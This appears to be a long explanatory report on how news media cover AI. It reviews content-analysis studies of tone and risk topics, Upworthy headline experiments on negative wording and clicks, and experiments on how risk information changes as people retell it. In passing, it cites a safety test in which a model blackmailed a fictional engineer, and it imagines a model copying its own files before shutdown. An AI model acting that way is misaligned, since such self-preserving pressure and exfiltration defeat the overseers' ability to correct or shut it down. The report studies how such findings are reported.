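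Later studies have had mixed results. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of reporting in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found the reporting more critical than the usual complaint about hype implies. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading US dailies were generally cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it.

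That last finding may help explain a much more positive result from the media-monitoring company Carma, which analysed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets. It classed 57% of coverage as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma sells media analysis to organisations, so its figures deserve more caution than those from a study with published data, but the prominence of executives resembles what Brennen and Nielsen found in 2018.

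### Countries and political leanings

Two other studies found a regional gap like Piper and Pearman's. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared AI headlines in 12 countries. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on AI adoption that summarises their results, most headlines were neutral, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones. About 24% of headlines from the richer countries of the Global North were negative. Outlets in the Global South emphasised innovation more, and ethics and privacy less. Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News*, found CNN more negative than Al Jazeera English and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, but their sample was only 44 stories.

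A milder tone is not necessarily more accurate. The Chinese state owns China Daily and promotes AI, so the paper has reasons to criticize AI less. English-language outlets in China and the Gulf also write partly for foreigners, and local readers may see different coverage in Chinese or Arabic.

Within the United States, the general negativity of news explains less about the tone of AI coverage. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, largely because they were more concerned that AI would magnify social biases. Yet AllSides' *Research Shows News Headlines Have Gotten More Negative* reports that, in Rozado's data, right-leaning outlets had more negative headlines across all subjects. If AI coverage simply followed an outlet's usual tone, conservative outlets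 should have been more hostile to AI, so an outlet's views on AI and the politics around it must also matter.

### Which risks reach the news

An article about job losses and one about a stress test can be equally negative, so tone alone does not show how much attention safety research gets. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which harms appear in the news. They collected 31,252 articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify 12,385 that described a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into the seven categories of an MIT risk database.

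Among the US articles in this group, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms and 31.1% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Another category, safety, failures and limitations, appeared in 20.0%, about the same share as discrimination (20.2%) and misinformation (19.5%). An article could fall into more than one category. Israel had the highest share for safety and failures of the six countries, at 21.4%.

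That category is much wider than AI safety research because it combines dangerous capabilities with ordinary unreliability. In left-leaning US outlets, Allaham and colleagues found complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails are crude and easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping human control. Malicious use appeared in similar shares of articles, 43.1% in right-leaning outlets and 36.2% in left-leaning ones, but the outlets could be worried about opposite things. Some right-leaning outlets accused the government of using AI to push a leftist agenda, while some left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda.

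*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms (2025)*, an earlier study also led by Allaham, covers 27 countries over the same period and gives extinction its own category, existential risk. Of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, 50.6% covered societal risks and 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, covered existential ones. In the six-country study, about 40% of AI articles reported a negative effect. If the same was true across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in roughly 3% of all AI articles. The two studies probably share many articles, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

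Seven percent is lower than one might expect from the complaint that newspapers are obsessed with killer robots. But counting articles gives a brief mention on an inside page the same weight as a front-page story, and doesn't measure how many people read either.

Close reading can show how journalists present the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but not how often they do so. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova's master's thesis at the London School of Economics, examines UK news to identify who promotes that idea and whose views are missing.

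None of this research covers the incidents and warnings of 2026. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, a period that includes the month of the blackmail headlines. Carma's data end in December 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how extinction became a mainstream subject in September 2026. Extinction's share of coverage that month was presumably well above 7%, but these studies don't measure it.

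### Why the studies disagree

Someone looking for a study to support almost any view of AI coverage could find one in this table.

| Study | Period | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garvey and Maskal | 1956–2018 | News data, scored by Google's software | No support for claims of negative coverage |
| *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News* | January 2018–November 2023 | 24,827 articles on generative AI, scored by a language model | Neutral to positive overall, but neutral to negative on regulation and security |
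| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022–May 2023 | 5,846 articles from 18 free sites, coded by software and partly by hand | More danger after ChatGPT |
| Piper and Pearman | January 2022–September 2024 | 8,924 articles from 12 outlets, labelled by two language models | 33.1% negative in North America, 13% to 15% elsewhere |
| Middle East AI News, on Carma's study | 2025 | 12,000 articles from 500 outlets | 57% positive |

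The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. A dataset that ends in 2018 contains mostly news about a technology that few people had used, and an average over several decades can hide a recent change.

The studies also draw on different newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues left out The New York Times and The Washington Post because of their paywalls, but those two papers supply much of Piper and Pearman's North American sample. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles on their list for the six-country study, partly because of paywalls. Even one journalist can account for a noticeable share of the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, and Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of them.

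Results also depend on whether researchers code headlines or whole articles. Headlines are so short that many have no clear tone, as in the 12-country comparison. But an editor can also put the most frightening part of a balanced article in the headline. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of UK headlines from early 2023, which found that they were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. A study of the full articles might have found a calmer mix. Headline studies are better than article studies for learning what people see as they scroll, but worse for learning what journalists wrote.

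Sentiment software can misjudge how a news story portrays AI because it scores the mood of the text. For example, it could rate the invented headline "AI spots deadly cancers that doctors missed" as negative because of the words "deadly", "cancers" and "missed", although a person would say it portrays AI positively. Ryazanov and colleagues complain that such tools are often black boxes, which makes it hard to see where a score came from. Language models can be asked directly how a text portrays AI, but their answers vary with the model and the wording of the question. Piper and Pearman found only low to moderate agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini on which moral keywords were most common.

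A study may measure something other than negativity. *An Alien in the Newsroom (2024)* scores 1,682 newspaper headlines for "AI anxiety", based on how far they present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans, so an admiring headline about a machine that taught itself chess could presumably score high.

Tone also varies with an article's subject. In Piper and Pearman's North American sample, articles about politics were the most negative, and those about media, entertainment and law were also fairly negative. Articles about healthcare, finance and computer chips were more favorable. A researcher who samples a newspaper's business pages will therefore find more positive coverage of AI than one who samples its politics pages.

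### Tone and the underlying research

Even a perfect measure of tone would not reveal distortion, because tone does not show whether a headline is accurate. Engadget's correct headline about the false homicide tip would be scored as alarm, and DEV Community's misleading headline about OpenAI's forecasts as optimism.

To tell whether coverage is lopsided, researchers need to compare the share of stories that are negative with the share of research findings that are. Suppose AI companies and outside evaluators publish 200 safety tests in a year, of which 40 find serious misbehaviour and 160 find nothing worrying. Newspapers report 30 of the 40 and 10 of the 160. Three-quarters of the stories are then negative, compared with a fifth of the tests, even if every story describes its test accurately. If 150 of the 200 tests had found serious misbehaviour, the same proportion of negative stories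 would have matched the research.

The first pattern would not prove that editors had done anything wrong, either. Most readers know that newspapers do not report every bridge that passes inspection. The selection misleads readers only if they take the stories as a fair sample of the tests and conclude that most models fail.

These content analyses coded the news but not the research, so they cannot show which of these patterns, if either, is real. Researchers could apply the same questions to system cards and safety papers, then compare the answers with those for the news. That comparison would still leave out unpublished tests. If companies mostly don't disclose their failures, news that seems too negative compared with the published research could still be more positive than the full set of results warrants.

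## Experiments on negativity and headline clicks

If newspapers do report alarming safety tests more readily than reassuring ones, readers' preferences may be part of the reason. Editors have long believed that bad news sells, and news websites can test this by counting clicks on headlines. Researchers reanalysed thousands of these headline tests from one popular site and found that negative words attracted slightly more clicks, while words associated with fear attracted slightly fewer.

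### Why bad news might attract attention

In 2001 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman attributed negativity bias in humans and other animals partly to inborn dispositions and partly to experience. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* quotes them and describes an explanation of each kind. The evolutionary explanation is that attention to bad news helps trigger the fight-or-flight response that animals need to survive. The social explanation is that members of a community that feels threatened by conflict and uncertainty learn to expect bad news and watch for it.

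Roy Baumeister and his colleagues made an evolutionary argument for alertness to danger in a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023). They wrote that someone who overlooks an opportunity may regret it, but someone who ignores a danger "even once may end up maimed or dead". If false alarms do little harm and missed dangers are fatal, people who react quickly to possible threats are more likely to survive.

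Mao, Leong and colleagues argue in *Differentiation drives the erosion of positivity on social media* that negative information is more varied than positive information, so social media users who want to stand out can do so more easily by being negative. This explanation does not require people to prefer bad news. Safety research may have a similar imbalance, since a model that behaves as intended gives a reporter much the same story every time, while each failure is different.

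### Bodily reactions to news

If the bias is inborn, it should appear in most countries. In a 2019 study, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir looked for it in 17 countries on six continents. They measured people's heart rate variability and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Both were higher on average during negative news stories than positive ones, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*.

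Responses varied a lot around the average. Some countries showed no statistically significant bias, though this may be because too few people took part there. Individuals also differed greatly, and PsyPost's *Negative news evokes stronger psychophysiological reactions than positive news* adds that these differences had little to do with which country people came from. This is equally hard to reconcile with the theory that national culture teaches people to fear bad news and the theory that everybody inherits the same reflex. Soroka and his co-authors concluded that positive news has a large audience too.

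Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated the test in the Netherlands and registered their plans in advance. They describe their evidence for the skin conductance result as only "suggestive". Negative news did increase activity in the muscle above the eyebrow, which people use to frown. Participants said negative news made them feel worse, but they said positive news aroused them more.

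Sensors record how people react to news they are shown, which may differ from what they would choose to read. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, therefore tracked what roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews chose to read over six months. They too found that some people consistently favoured negative stories more strongly than others did. The preference may also be brief. In *The Paradox of Negative News*, an experiment with real news in a social media feed, participants engaged more with negative stories at first, but the difference faded after a few seconds.

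### How headlines earn money

The publisher of a printed newspaper knew how many copies it sold but not which articles sold them. A website can measure the response to each article almost immediately. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a click earns money. The article page carries advertisements, and the publisher can charge more for them when it can target them using the reader's past behaviour. A reader who arrives from a social media feed may also become a subscriber.

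US newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022, while their income from readers stayed near $11 billion. Capozza and colleagues give two reasons to think clicks still matter despite this decline. Digital advertising, whose price depends on measured engagement, grew from 17% to 48% of newspaper companies' advertising revenue between 2011 and 2022. Publishers that rely on subscriptions also need clicks, because they find new subscribers through social media and news aggregators.

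These incentives may already have changed headlines. Capozza and colleagues report that major German newspapers are considerably more likely to use emotional headlines online than in print. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) argue that outlets compete for engagement instead of reader satisfaction, which leaves a lasting gap between the news people want and the news they get. Readers may click on a headline because it interests them and still regret opening the article.

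Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, required its editors to write at least 25 headlines for each story. The editors picked a few, and the site showed each one to a random share of visitors, counted the clicks and then showed everyone the winner. At its peak, Upworthy reached more people than The New York Times. It later gave its test records to researchers, who published them as the Upworthy Research Archive.

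### The Upworthy trials

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) published the main analysis of these records, *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They obtained 22,743 randomised trials from January 2013 to April 2015, with about 105,000 headline versions, 370 million impressions (each a single display of a headline to a visitor) and 5.7 million clicks.

The Upworthy trials have an advantage over most research on bad news because each trial compared different headlines for the same story. Any difference in clicks beyond chance must therefore come from how the editors presented the story. By contrast, stories about murders may attract more readers than stories about gardening for many reasons besides negativity.

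Robertson and colleagues also had little freedom to choose an analysis that favoured their theory. They developed their method on a separate sample of the tests, and the journal accepted their plan before they received the 22,743 trials. They then filtered the trials by rules they had set in advance, which left 12,448 trials and 53,699 headlines. The larger totals, which Nieman Lab and others repeated, are from before this filtering.

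The researchers used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful". They modeled how the share of each kind in a headline related to its click rate, adjusting for the headline's length, its complexity and the age of the site. When the share of negative words was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a click were 1.5% higher. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, one negative word increases that share by about one and a half standard deviations, so each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

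The result held when the researchers used other dictionaries and when they removed the tests in which Upworthy had also varied the picture. Two teams had independently submitted papers on the same data with the same conclusion before they began working together, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

Other features of a headline affected clicks more. A headline one standard deviation longer than average had about 4% higher odds of a click, and a similar increase in moral language lowered the odds by about 2.4%. The effect of length is encouraging for anyone who wants reporters to add qualifiers such as "in a fictional test" to headlines, since extra words did not generally put off Upworthy's visitors. But the researchers did not test qualifiers, and the extra words in Upworthy's headlines usually teased the reader.

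Negative wording is also a poor predictor of how any single headline will perform. In one trial, Upworthy tested four headlines for a story about a girl's answers to questions about cartoons. The most successful ended with "But It Still Crushed Me" and had a click rate of 1.10%. The least successful included the phrase "Something Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In" and had a click rate of 0.66%. Both are negative, yet the first attracted two-thirds more clicks per impression.

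### Fear, sadness and group identity

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would increase clicks and that words associated with joy would reduce them. The results supported their predictions about sadness and joy, contradicted the one about fear, and were inconclusive about anger.

| Words associated with | Predicted effect on clicks | Change in odds of a click, per standard deviation |
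|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More | +0.7% |
| Joy | Fewer | −0.9% |
| Fear | More | −0.7% |
| Anger | More | No clear effect |

The fear result bears most directly on AI safety. Headlines about machines that blackmail, escape or kill everyone appeal to fear far more than to sadness. If Upworthy's visitors were typical, making such a headline more frightening would slightly reduce its clicks.

The evolutionary theory predicts that threats should attract the most readers, so it is unclear why fear in headlines did not attract them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger matter more when people share stories publicly than when they open them privately. Some people also avoid the news because it is negative, and they may avoid frightening headlines most.

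The researchers measured emotions with a different dictionary and in a separate model, and a word such as "terrifying" could count as both fearful and negative, so the result does not show that fear cancels the general effect of negative words. The emotion dictionary also scores words one at a time. It might give a low fear score to South First's headline about AI killing us all by the end of the decade, because "kill" is the only obviously threatening word.

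Group identity had a larger effect than any of these emotions. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 headlines from the same archive. Negative language alone increased the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, close to their sum. Negativity about groups the reader did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group.

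The 4.3% is consistent with Robertson's 2.3%, which is the effect of each extra negative word, but it is not independent confirmation because both studies used Upworthy's tests.

AI news gives readers many groups to dislike, including technology billionaires, doomsayers and perhaps the machines themselves. A headline that accuses an AI company of gambling with people's lives may attract clicks more because readers dislike the company than because they fear the danger. This is a guess, since Upworthy's headlines come from a time when few people had strong feelings about AI companies.

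### How much a negative word is worth

An increase of 2.3% sounds larger than it is, because few people click in the first place. The calculation for all the trials is short:

5.7 million clicks ÷ 370 million impressions = 1.54%, or 154 clicks per 10,000 impressions

154 × 0.023 ≈ 3.5 extra clicks per 10,000 impressions

One negative word therefore adds about 4 clicks for every 10,000 times the site shows a headline. A reporter could correctly write that negative words make people "2.3% more likely to click", but some readers would think the click rate rose from 1.5% to 3.8%, when it rose to less than 1.6%.

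The money involved is also small. If each click earned a publisher two cents (an invented figure), one negative word would add about $7 to the earnings of a headline shown a million times. But the word costs nothing to add, and a publisher that runs thousands of stories can collect the gain on all of them.

An editor could not have detected this effect from one test. According to *LOLA* (2024), a study of methods for testing headlines, the average version in Upworthy's headline tests had 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks. One negative word would add about one click, while chance typically moves the count by about seven in either direction. An editor would need to show each version about two million times to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3% effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

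Newsrooms could still drift towards negative headlines without anyone noticing. If editors copy whatever won the last test, and negative versions win slightly more than their share, headlines will gradually become more negative. It is unclear whether this happened at Upworthy. In the headlines its editors tested, positive words were slightly more common (2.83% of all words) than negative ones (2.62%).

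About 9,850 of every 10,000 impressions did not lead to a click, so a qualifier that appears only in the article rarely reaches people who see the headline.

### Doubts about the data

In a reply to the study, Upworthy's managers played down the finding. They said that the headlines were a decade old, that the effects were modest and that a negative word doesn't make a headline negative. One of their examples is "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong", which contains two negative words but is plainly meant to cheer people up. They also said that Upworthy no longer tests headlines and leaves them to its editors' judgment.

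Upworthy has an obvious interest in not looking like a site that profits from misery, but its point about word counts is good. If many of the headlines the researchers counted as negative were really cheerful, and these attracted no extra clicks, then truly negative headlines have a larger effect than the researchers found. But if readers particularly enjoy seeing haters proved wrong, part of the measured effect comes from a preference for happy endings.

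It is harder to assess how much the age of the data matters. In *Do negative headlines drive news traffic?*, a review for a trade association of digital publishers, Price (2023) accepts the results but doubts that they would be the same today. Upworthy's style was new in 2013, and readers have seen a lot of it since. Nieman Lab reported that the effect of positive and negative words had already declined during the study, which would suggest that little of it is left. But Robertson and colleagues reported only that click rates in general fell as the site aged, and this could happen without any change in the advantage of negative words.

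Price made a mistake as well, writing that the researchers found no difference in clicks between stories on different subjects. They actually found that stories about entertainment and people attracted more clicks than average, while stories about government and the economy attracted fewer.

A more serious doubt came from Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive and reported that a technical fault meant 22% of the tests may not have been properly random. From June 2013 to January 2014, a system that stored copies of Upworthy's pages probably showed every visitor the same version for a while, then switched to another. Visitors at different times of day may differ, so differences in clicks could reflect the time of day as well as the headline. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. Another team, which had compared 24,333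 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks, reran its analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results too.

The archive also contains only total impressions and clicks for each version, not data on individual visitors. No reanalysis can therefore show whether the average effect comes from a slight preference that nearly everyone shares or a strong one in a minority. The studies of bodily reactions and of SmartNews users make it likely that visitors differed a good deal.

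### Other sites, other readers

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* provides the strongest evidence against a general claim that "negativity drives online news consumption." It combines more than 150,000 headline experiments from 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement. The results varied sharply between platforms, so negative wording could have increased engagement at Upworthy even if that effect is not typical.

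The researchers then ran five experiments with 8,369 people to find out why platforms differ. The differences seemed to depend on what readers wanted. People looking for credible news tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, which made them less inclined to read the article. For people looking for enjoyment, the same language could make a headline more appealing. Participants rated how likely they were to read each article, but people don't always click on what they say they would.

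This explanation would fit Upworthy if most of its visitors came for entertainment, as seems likely for a site known for viral stories. It would also mean an alarming headline about AI could gain readers for an entertainment site but lose them for a newspaper that people trust for facts. The negative articles that Piper and Pearman counted in leading North American newspapers would then be hard to explain by clicks alone.

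Evidence from social media is also mixed. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) found that negative posts by 97 news organisations received about 15% fewer reactions on Facebook than other posts. But *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. Neither study randomly varied the wording of the same story, so they can't separate the appeal of negative language from the appeal of the events.

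None of these studies measured accuracy. Clicks give editors a reason to distort a story only when the version that attracts more readers also goes beyond the evidence.

### The missing experiment on AI headlines

These studies do not report how negative or frightening words affect clicks on AI stories. Robertson and colleagues sorted Upworthy's headlines into subjects that include entertainment, government and the economy, parenting, and women's rights, but not technology. The effect of negative words was strongest for headlines about government and the economy. AI stories about regulation or jobs might resemble those headlines more than stories about a laboratory test would.

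Researchers have begun to run headline experiments on environmental news, which, like AI safety, combines science with long-term danger. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) rewrote environmental headlines to emphasise opportunity and progress towards future goals, as another way to engage readers. The closest evidence on caveats is still the health research by Bott's team, in which they did not reduce readers' interest.

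A direct test would be fairly simple for a large news site. It could take one accurate article about a stress test and show visitors one of four headlines at random:

| | Without the qualifier | With the qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | AI model blackmails engineer | AI model blackmails fictional engineer in safety test |
| **Frightening** | Terrifying AI model blackmails engineer | Terrifying AI model blackmails fictional engineer in safety test |

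The site would count clicks and then ask a sample of visitors, including those who did not click, whether the engineer was a real person. This would test whether the qualifier reduces clicks and whether it prevents misunderstanding about the engineer. Measuring an effect on clicks as small as Upworthy's would take millions of impressions, but a few hundred answers per headline might be enough to measure the effect on understanding, because the qualifier states the answer to the question.

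### How small preferences add up

Editors can make coverage lopsided by choosing among accurate stories, as in the invented example of the 200 safety tests, and readers then choose again from what editors publish. In a second invented example, suppose researchers publish 100 findings, of which 20 are alarming. An editor reports 60% of the alarming findings and 20% of the others. Readers then open 60% of the reports on alarming findings and 20% of the other reports.

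The editor reports 12 of the 20 alarming findings and 16 of the other 80, so 12 of the 28 stories, or 43%, are alarming. Readers then open 60% of the alarming stories and 20% of the others. On average, each reader opens 7.2 alarming stories and 3.2 others, so 69% of the stories they open are alarming.

The result depends on how much more often a gate passes alarming findings than others, which is three times as often here. If this ratio is *r* and there are *n* gates, then

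alarming findings ÷ other findings = (20 ÷ 80) × *rⁿ*

The table compares the invented ratio with two that borrow their size from the Upworthy studies.

| How much more often each gate passes alarming findings | After one gate | After two gates | After three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as often (invented) | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| 14.1% more often (as for negativity about other groups) | 22% | 25% | 27% |
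| 2.3% more often (as for one negative word) | 20.4% | 20.7% | 21.1% |

If each gate favored alarming stories only as weakly as readers favored a single negative word in a headline, it would take about 48 gates to raise the share of alarming stories to 43%. The preference that Robertson and colleagues measured is therefore far too weak to make coverage heavily lopsided in a few gates. If coverage of AI safety is lopsided, the main cause must be something stronger, such as editors' choice of stories.

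The Upworthy trials do not measure how strong that choice is, because each one compared headlines for a single story. Readers might care little whether a headline contains the word "awful" and still much prefer a story about blackmail to one about a model that passed its tests. Estimating the ratio for editors would require the missing comparison between published safety research and the news about it.

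Some steps between research and news coverage may favour reassuring findings. If 20% of a company's results are alarming, and it is three times as likely to announce a reassuring result as an alarming one, only about 8% of the results it announces will be alarming. An editor with an equally strong preference for alarming results would bring the share back to 20%, but the coverage would match the research only because the two biases cancelled out.

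## Experiments on how risk stories change in retelling

Readers may describe a story about an AI safety test to friends, usually from memory. Reporters retell each other's stories, and AI assistants summarise them for people who never open the originals. Psychologists have measured what information about a risk is lost as people pass it on, and other researchers have run similar tests on language models. The human experiments mostly used chemicals, nuclear power and invented stories, so applying their results to AI safety takes some guesswork.

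### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge hazards by more than expected deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic described two qualities that make a hazard feel worse: how much people dread it and how unfamiliar it is. Dread risks are those people see as catastrophic, deadly, uncontrollable and involuntary, such as nuclear accidents or terrorism. Food additives and chlorinated water rank low on dread. According to *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018), people avoid dread risks more than other risks with the same death toll, and want governments to regulate them more strictly. A hazard is unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects.

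How AI rates on Slovic's scales of dread and unfamiliarity depends on the danger. Human extinction caused by an uncontrollable AI would presumably score high on both. A chatbot's wrong answer to a cooking question would score low on dread, and regular users are probably used to such mistakes. These ratings are inferences from Slovic's definitions. To test them, researchers would have to ask people to rate several AI dangers separately, alongside hazards such as nuclear power, because a single rating for "AI" would combine extinction with minor errors.

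Dread may stop growing once the number of people at risk is large enough. *The Risks We Dread*, a set of nine experiments on dangers such as diseases and earthquakes, found that people dread events that could kill roughly 100 to 150 people, about the size of a typical social circle. If dread peaks there, readers may find a story about AI killing everyone little more frightening than one about it killing everyone they know.

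### The social amplification of risk

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and his colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework, which describes how a minor risk can cause great alarm while a deadlier one attracts little attention. In plain terms, it has five steps:

1. Something happens, or researchers report a danger.
2. Some people and organisations notice it and pick out certain features.
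3. They interpret those features and compare them with what they have heard elsewhere.
4. They pass on their own version. Kasperson called them "amplification stations", and *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception* lists scientists, news media, opinion leaders and ordinary people among them.
5. Their audiences respond, sometimes with effects far beyond the original harm. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* gives lawsuits, insurance costs and lost trust in institutions as examples.

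In the blackmail case, the test result was the event, and the reporters who left out the test's conditions were stations. A company publishing fewer test results in response to the headlines would be one of the wider effects.

Despite its name, the framework also covers risks that come to seem smaller as people retell them. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a later restatement, calls it a conceptual framework and "not a theory". The framework is compatible with almost any outcome, since every station can make a risk seem larger or smaller. Researchers need experiments to find out which happens, and to which details.

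*Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* tested the last step in retelling, the effect on the audience, using messages about AI health advice. People who saw messages emphasising the risks rated the advice as riskier than people who saw messages emphasising the benefits, and the messages had a larger effect than the other two factors in the experiment. But there was no neutral message for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the risk messages raising perceived risk and how much from the benefit messages lowering it.

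### Fifteen chains about a chemical

In a transmission chain, one person reads or hears something and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method over 90 years ago, when he watched British participants gradually reshape a Native American story to fit their own culture.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people passed on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. They ran 15 chains of up to 10 people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views, then discussed triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on.

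Most of the content was soon lost. In a chain that the researchers present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second passed on 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. The chains ended up focusing on different subjects, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

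The tone changed because favourable statements disappeared faster than unfavourable ones. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that by the tenth person the number of positive statements had fallen to about 11% of its starting level, and the number of negative statements to about 24%. A message that began with equal numbers of each would therefore end up 69% negative:

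0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.11) ≈ 0.69

"Amplification" here means that negative statements made up a larger share of the message. The last listeners heard fewer negative statements about triclosan than the first, but the number of positive statements fell proportionally more. Most people made the message more alarming, though some made it more reassuring. Those who considered triclosan dangerous were somewhat more likely to drop the positive statements.

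Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains, using a simple rule for how a message changes its listener's mind. On a scale from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous),

new rating = old rating + *s* × (negative share of the message − old rating)

The estimated strength of influence, *s*, was 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58. Even when the original message was neutral, small initial leanings tended to become extreme in the simulations, especially in groups of like-minded people.

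The real participants became less alarmed than this rule implies. The line that best fitted their answers also subtracted 0.14 from every change, so the same listener would have moved only to 0.44. Part of that gap may have arisen because the researchers first asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, and about triclosan only afterwards, since hardly anyone had heard of it. The loss of positive statements is therefore better established than the simulated shift towards extreme opinions.

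### Ambiguous events

Readers can interpret some statements as either good or bad news. For example, a reader told that a model copied its own files before a shutdown could take this for a routine backup or an attempted escape.

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues gave 92 chains of four people a story to retell that contained clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events. The negative events survived retelling better than the positive ones, and people increasingly retold the ambiguous events as negative. The second result matters more for accuracy because a story can become more alarming even if nobody leaves anything out.

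The researchers also showed participants videos designed to raise or lower their anxiety, but the videos made no difference to how negative the retellings were. In a later experiment with 146 people, also about triclosan, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* found that stress led to a smaller rise in concern. Neither result supports the idea that anxious people are the ones who spread alarm.

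The 2017 study did not tell participants that the story was true. Piers Kelly pointed out in a journal-club discussion, Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), that fiction needs problems to be interesting, whereas listeners will accept a dull account of real events. Participants may therefore have kept the bad events because they made a better story. This objection applies less to the triclosan chains, where participants were discussing a real product.

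### Nuclear power, food additives and a second look at the source

Jagiello and Hills compared a dread risk, nuclear energy, with a milder one, food additives. People passed written messages along 14 chains, seven for each topic. The first person in each chain read four documents with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position, where one person saw only the fifth person's message and another also read the original documents.

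At each retelling, people dropped 37% of the statements they had received about nuclear energy and 35% of those about food additives. If that rate stayed constant, only about a quarter of the nuclear statements would survive three retellings. People also distorted many of the statements they passed on, at similar rates for both topics.

The messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall (74% of statements, against 65% for food additives), and they became more negative along the chain. The messages about food additives showed no significant trend. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster for dread risks, but their direct test found no significant difference between the two trends. The experiment also compared only two topics, which differ in many ways besides dread. For instance, the nuclear documents described Chernobyl and Fukushima, and food additives have no equally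 famous disasters.

Rereading the original documents made people's messages more accurate but apparently no less negative. People who reread them distorted 20% of statements, against 61% for those who did not, and added much more new material to the message. Yet in the nuclear chains, their messages were not significantly less negative than the others, and both groups were more negative than the people who had started the chains. With only seven people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone. Still, it suggests that reading a balanced paper may correct the facts for someone who has already heard an alarming account without making their impression less negative.

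Prior knowledge helped somewhat. People who said they knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages and changed their own opinions less.

### What these chains leave out

Nobody edited the messages in these experiments, and only the first person in each chain saw the sources, except for those who reread the documents at the sixth position. A reporter can reread a system card or call the researchers, and an editor can ask where a claim came from. Several reporters may also work from the same document, so their mistakes don't necessarily accumulate as they do in a chain. However, participants had no incentive to attract readers. The results probably resemble conversation more than professional reporting, although a reporter who rewrites another outlet's story without opening the paper is much like the third person in a chain.

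Sharing a link, unlike retelling a story, requires no memory. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared the two using short stories that differed in one detail. In 360 retelling chains of three people each, stories with negative or threatening details survived better than neutral versions. When Acerbi asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories online, the negative detail made them more willing, but the threatening one made no clear difference. This fits the finding that fearful words did not bring Upworthy more clicks. A frightening detail about AI may therefore spread more easily in conversation than through online sharing.

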